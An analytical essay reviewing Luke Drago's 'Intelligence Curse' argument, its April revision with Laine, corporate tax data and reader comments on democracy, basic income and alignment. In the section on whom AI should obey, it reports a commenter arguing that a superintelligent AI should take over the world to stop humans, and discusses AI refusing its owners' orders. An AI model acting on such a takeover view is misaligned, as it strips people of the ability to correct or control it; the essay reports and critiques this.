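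The commenter is therefore probably right about the labs, at least while several of them compete. But Drago's main argument doesn't depend on the labs being rentiers. If competition keeps AI cheap, the companies that use it keep the savings, and the state can tax those companies instead. Cheap AI also replaces workers sooner. The commenter recognised this and thought that endless competition between labs would probably be even worse for ordinary people.

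Competition is a bigger problem for Drago's claim that AGI, unlike oil, would never push a state to diversify. He argues that AGI can't run out, and that the same few actors will probably control each new and better model. Even if AGI never runs out, a particular lab could lose its lead. A government that relied on taxes from one or two labs would therefore have good reason to look for other income, though that income need not come from its citizens' work.

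### Corporate tax as a warning sign

Drago's warning sign is a shift in where states get their revenue. His baseline is 2022, when corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States. He expects these shares to rise as wages disappear.

Nothing like this shows up yet among rich countries. Tax Foundation's *OECD tax revenue by country 2024* gives an average of 11.8% for the OECD's 38 members, almost the same as Drago's figure. The worldwide average is higher and has risen substantially, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) and two OECD releases, *Corporate tax revenues rise as global corporate tax rates continue to stabilise* (2025) and *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

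| Year | Corporate tax as a share of tax revenue, worldwide average |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 12.3% |
| 2021 | 15.9% |
| 2022 | 17.8% |
| 2023 | 17.3% |

AI can't have caused this rise, because almost all of it came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share then fell slightly in 2023, the latest year with data, so these figures are too old to show any effect of the AI systems now in use.

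Newer data might not settle the question either, because the share can rise for reasons unrelated to Drago's argument. Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* lists twelve places where it exceeds 40%, including Norway, Congo and Equatorial Guinea, but also Hong Kong and Malaysia. Often the share is high only because a government collects little from anyone else. OECD's *Corporate tax revenues* shows that African governments raise slightly less from companies than OECD members do (3.3% of GDP against 3.8%), but rely on that money more because their other taxes bring in less. Drago's test would work better if it also tracked tax from wages. If that revenue fell while company profits rose, it would be much closer to what he fears.

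### Schools and a basic income

Drago's answer about teachers is that nobody would have a reason to fund their schools. Parents without wages couldn't pay, and a state that taxed only companies would get no return from educated children. Drago applies the same reasoning to anything that makes people more productive or depends on their spare income. This is a good reply to the idea that some jobs are safe because customers prefer humans, but it doesn't cover governments that fund schools to please voters, the other motive in the inequality set out earlier.

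A basic income would give people money to spend on teachers and everything else, but Drago expects competition between states to rule out the taxes on AI labs that would fund it. Recent experience with corporate tax gives some reason to doubt this prediction. States already compete to attract companies, yet the OECD reports that tax rates have broadly stabilised and revenues remain historically high. An AI arms race might put more pressure on taxes, since governments would fear losing a war more than losing a factory.

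The labs are also far too small to pay for a basic income today. At their current rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year. Dividing all of that among Americans would give each person roughly $350 a year, and corporate income tax applies only to profits, which neither company reliably makes. To fund a real basic income, a government would have to tax the much larger group of companies that use AI. It could tax AI use within its borders, including the use of foreign models, so that the tax would not single out its own labs. Its businesses would still pay more for AI than their foreign competitors.

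*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different worry, which applies even if a state does introduce a basic income. If the state collected the wealth that AI produced and handed it out, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A later government could cut even generous payments, and people would have little power to object.

The paper also describes a milder outcome that Drago's essay leaves out, in which people stay well off through investments, redistribution or a basic income but lose their influence over the economy and the state. It treats mass poverty as the more extreme possibility. Much of Drago's argument about incentives would apply equally to the milder outcome, since people can lose their bargaining power long before they lose their income.

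## What the first readers said and what Drago changed

Most of the early discussion of the January essay took place on LessWrong, and readers raised many of the main objections within three days. The Substack version drew only a couple of comments. Few of the commenters doubted that AI could take most jobs. They disagreed more about what would follow, especially whether voters, well-designed AI or ordinary decency would protect people who no longer earned anything.

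### Whether democracy would survive

Drago had written that voters in healthy democracies could beat the curse. One LessWrong commenter, who had held views similar to Drago's for years, thought this too hopeful. The commenter believed that democracy depends on the economy and the army needing large numbers of people, and will give way to another system once they don't. A Substack reader asked whether Drago's reasoning implied that democracies last because they enrich their economic elites. If so, those elites would lose their reason to keep democracy once free and prosperous citizens stopped adding to their revenue.

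In the April series, Drago and Laine largely accept this. They write that citizens can bargain with their leaders because the leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". As evidence they cite *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later let states arm much of the population. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

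The paper's model explains why a state might become harsher even if nobody wants it to. States have to compete, so only the more competitive kinds of society survive. In an example with invented numbers, a society survives only if its strength is within 3 points of the strongest society possible. At first, the strongest scores 10 for strength and 8 for its people's welfare. A new technology then makes two more societies possible, one with strength 11 and welfare 9, the other with strength 15 and welfare 3. The minimum strength for survival rises from 7 to 12, and only the harshest society meets it. People end up worse off, even though the technology also made a better society possible.

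This supports the commenter's view of where democracies might end up, but not Drago's January forecast that the outcome would lock in within 1 to 5 years, since iron took centuries to replace bronze. A commenter on the April series similarly argued that economic effects are weak and slow, and that humanity was more likely to lose control through coups, propaganda or lobbying with AI. One of the two authors conceded that selection pressure is often slow, but replied that AI could bring a lot of change within a few years, and that coups and lobbying get easier as people's economic role shrinks. The point about coups is convincing, but an established democracy would probably hold at least one election in those few years, and newly unemployed voters could use it to tax the owners of AI.

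Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the powerful might avoid such a vote by abandoning one economically irrelevant group at a time while promising the rest that they were safe. They could continue until AI met all their own needs and drone armies guarded their enclaves. This would work best if job losses came slowly. If a tenth of voters lost their jobs before each election, the unemployed would not be a majority until the sixth election. On Drago's much faster timeline, they could be a majority by the first or second, though they would have had little time to organise.

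Drago's other hope was technology that keeps people economically relevant. The first commenter found it hard to think of any. Another commenter replied that such technology would have to be an extension of the human brain that could never work without the person, which AI agents clearly are not.

The April series lists many candidates, including better interfaces for directing AI, brain-computer interfaces, and AI models that individuals and small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge. Most of these would make people more productive without making them indispensable. Drago and Laine admit this is not a permanent fix and mainly want to gain time. In April 2025 they cited a trend that put AI almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. They expected breakthroughs to shorten that time, and progress has since sped up.

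### Whom AI systems should obey

In the January essay, Drago criticises AI safety researchers for concentrating on intent alignment, which means making AI obey its operator. He agrees that they must solve it, but points out that success would let "the actors that will be most afflicted by the intelligence curse" control AI. By "afflicted" he means that these actors would have the bad incentives, not suffer from them. For example, a government with no reason to feed its people would own AI that obeyed all its orders.

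A commenter concluded from this that researchers should aim for value alignment instead, so that AI acts on good values whatever its owner wants. The commenter even thought the best use of a superintelligent AI was to have it take over the world and stop humans from ruining things.

Drago replied that powerful actors would try to build AI that obeys them, and that alignment research already leans that way. He had seen little good work on giving AI values that its creators could not override. He thought Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, might be an exception. He also expected that AI would sell badly if it refused to help concentrate wealth and power, because the companies most likely to want that help are also important customers.

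Companies already buy AI models that refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons. But most customers lose nothing from these refusals. A model that refused to help an employer replace its staff, or a government track its critics, would be much harder to sell, so Drago's reply is convincing for the cases he cares about.

Someone else asked why the heads of AI labs would give up the chance to become "god-kings". The commenter who favoured value alignment gave several reasons. The lab heads might fear what unlimited power would do to them, or think it wrong to have that power. A democratic government or an angry mob might force them to give it up. They might also have to choose quickly between an AI with good values and one that kills everyone, if those were the only kinds researchers knew how to build. More research on value alignment would make them more likely to have the first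 option.

A later commenter objected to value alignment because nobody could correct a ruling AI's values if developers got them wrong. Even good values might have unforeseen effects, as the industrial revolution did on the climate. People also disagree about which values are right. An AI that maximized happiness might replace humans with conscious machines that need fewer resources to keep happy. The commenter preferred intent alignment, perhaps with a United Nations commission giving the orders, and would accept an AI leader only if people could vote it out.

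These objections are strong against an AI that rules the world, but much weaker against one that only refuses to help with a coup or mass surveillance. Such an AI would not need to hold power, and its developers could still change it. Drago's argument assumes obedient AI, so even this limited refusal would be enough to defeat it.

In the April series, Drago and Laine keep the idea of obedient AI but want it to obey individual users. They propose "alignment to the user", in which each person has AI agents that closely reflect their judgement and knowledge. The agents would earn money for that person, and the state would tax the income. This would restore the state's financial interest in its citizens, but only if companies had a reason to hire people's agents instead of running their own. Drago and Laine think people's taste and local knowledge would give companies that reason. But once an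 agent had learned these, its owner would contribute little except ownership, and the arrangement would depend on laws that protected it.

### Whether the people in charge would care

A commenter challenged Drago's claim that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." The commenter pointed out that you generally can't pay a legislator $400 to kill someone who pays no taxes and doesn't vote. Fear of prison explains part of this, but the commenter thought most legislators would refuse even if they were certain to get away with it. The commenter also cited the Covid lockdowns, which cost the United States a lot of tax revenue and mainly protected the elderly. That example is weaker, because older people vote in large numbers and many younger people were afraid too.

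Another commenter answered that people tolerate harm much more easily when it is far away. Most shoppers would rather buy a $5 T-shirt made by a badly paid child than a $100 one made locally by a well-paid worker. Likewise, an owner who told an AI to raise profits could say he never intended the deaths that followed.

Drago agreed and added an example. In 2021 the United States expanded its child tax credit, a payment to families. He said the expansion lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty, "a near 50% reduction". He also quoted an early study that found the first payments cut the share of low-income families without enough food by 7.5 percentage points, or a quarter. Congress let the expansion lapse anyway, and child poverty jumped the following year.

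Drago's two poverty figures measure different things. The 3.7 million matches an estimate by Columbia University researchers for December 2021 alone. They found that the credit cut child poverty by about 30% that month. The "near 50%" matches the fall in the Census Bureau's annual child poverty rate from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, but other pandemic aid contributed to that fall. Drago was right that the rate then jumped, reaching 12.4% in 2022.

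The example shows that goodwill in Congress was too weak to save a programme that worked, but it also counts against Drago's theory. Poor children are future taxpayers, and many earlier American programmes that invested in them repaid their cost. The government therefore had some financial reason to keep helping these children, yet it stopped while the economy still needed workers. If governments neglect people even when investing in them pays, financial incentives explain less of what governments do today than Drago suggests, and removing those incentives might change less than he suggests.

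A later commenter thought that very little goodwill might be enough, because AI would make helping people so cheap. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and the owners of 1% of it gave away 1% of their income, they would give away a tenth of what the world produces today. That is far more than it would take to end extreme poverty at today's prices. The argument's main weakness is that AI could make land and energy much more expensive.

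The commenter compared these kind owners to vegans, who care about animals even though they gain nothing from it. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because vegans haven't stopped factory farming. But farmers make money from the animals they keep, while nobody would need to keep unemployed people poor to profit from AI. So a few generous owners could do much more for people than vegans can do for farm animals, unless other owners wanted the same land and energy.

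The January essay already allows for "benevolent charity from powerful actors" as the best case. In the April series, Drago and Laine add that abundance might keep people comfortable, but nobody should trust an arrangement in which they have no power. That is a good reply to anyone who would be satisfied with charity. In making it, Drago and Laine also concede that mass poverty is not the only likely result.

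One commenter argued that no arrangement of this kind could last, because natural selection eventually removes anyone unproductive, even from a utopia. Drago asked how that would happen in a country with a robust welfare state. The commenter didn't know exactly, but thought that preventing it would take complete control over a chaotic universe. Another reader replied that AI systems might copy themselves without mutation, or that there might be only one, and that selection would then have little to act on. *Anarchy as Architect* gives a more useful version of the commenter's argument, because it specifies that states are competing and explains how the losing ones disappear.

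The commenter who raised the $400 bribe also had a more basic objection, that AI would probably kill everyone within Drago's 1 to 5 years. To this commenter, a world of a few rich owners and mass poverty seemed better than that. When a reader of the April series raised the same point, one of the authors answered that job losses won't matter if a hostile superintelligence kills everyone in 2027, but that somebody should prepare in case it doesn't. This is a fair reason to study the curse, but it doesn't show that the curse is more urgent than the risk of extinction.

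### What changed in the April series

The January essay's Substack page now opens with a notice that the essay "is out of date" and directs readers to the April series. The successor chapter, "Defining the Intelligence Curse", repeats much of the original word for word, including the sentence about the goodness of their hearts, but omits some of the boldest claims.

| | January essay | April series |
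|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | More than 90% likely within 1 to 20 years | "A very real chance" in the next few years |
| Time until the outcome locks in | 1 to 5 years | Successor chapter gives no figure |
| Ways AGI resembles coal or oil | Four | Three, without the claim that AGI replaces people as fuel |
| Who controls AGI | Mainly the labs and their home states | Also the makers of chips, robots and electricity |
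| Analyst and laptop example | Part of the main argument | Moved to a chapter on jobs |

The chapter on jobs describes "pyramid replacement", in which companies stop hiring beginners, then lay off junior staff and work their way up until a few have no human employees. In January, Drago had asked why any company wouldn't simply fire its analysts. Drago and Laine now expect most companies to move slowly, and say that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could delay them further.

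The most important addition in the successor chapter is a sentence in which Drago and Laine write that AI and robots will also replace people in the military and the government bureaucracy, which would make the curse stronger than the resource curse. An army funded by oil still needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. The addition fills much of the gap in the original argument about why rulers would stop fearing their citizens.

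Drago and Laine also say more about a universal basic income, arguing that governments are already short of money and that the economy won't grow fast enough to fund large payments until general-purpose robots arrive. Office workers could therefore lose their jobs before the money to support them exists. This is a better argument than the two sentences in the January essay, although it suggests that a basic income would come late rather than never. They also repeat the claim about competition between states.

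Drago had promised several follow-ups, including a post on comparative advantage that was "coming soon" but does not seem to have appeared. The jobs chapter covers some of the same ground by citing the researcher Matthew Barnett, who argues that wages could collapse if AI multiplied the supply of labour while land and capital stayed scarce. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These odds are alarming, but Barnett is much less certain of his forecast than Drago is of the outcome his essay presents as the default.

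The promised discussion of Norway and Oman did appear, but its emphasis had changed. In January, Drago had hinted that Norway's model might be a solution. By April, he and Laine doubted that many countries could copy it, so they put more weight on diversification, meaning an economy that depends on many people's work. They hope to push states toward diversification by developing technology that keeps people useful.

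Drago and Laine devote a whole chapter to solutions, with three aims: prevent AI catastrophes, spread AI widely and make institutions more democratic. The chapter puts less weight on voting than the January essay did, because they now doubt that institutions alone can hold out against the incentives. Their policies include banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

They also oppose locking down the labs or merging them into one national project, which they call the most likely way to trigger the curse. Many people who worry about AI killing everyone want that kind of control. Drago and Laine answer that it would be harder for a rogue AI to take over a world where powerful AI was widespread. They accept that this depends on AI not improving itself extremely quickly. If it did, spreading the technology would mostly give more people the chance to create a rogue AI.

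### The name and its later use

One commenter wanted to call the idea "The Intelligence Resource Curse", so that people would think of the resource curse rather than the supposed misery of being cleverer than everyone else. Drago thought the longer name would be hard to remember. He had searched Twitter and found "the intelligence curse" in only 24 earlier tweets, so he saw little risk of confusion. Another reader still preferred the longer name, but Drago kept the shorter one.

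The name has since spread mainly through Drago and Laine themselves. They discussed the April series on the Limitless Podcast, and Drago alone was the guest on *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The AI podcast Cognitive Revolution later reran that interview as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. These episodes took the phrase well beyond LessWrong, but Drago was a guest on all of them, so they are poor evidence that other people have adopted it.
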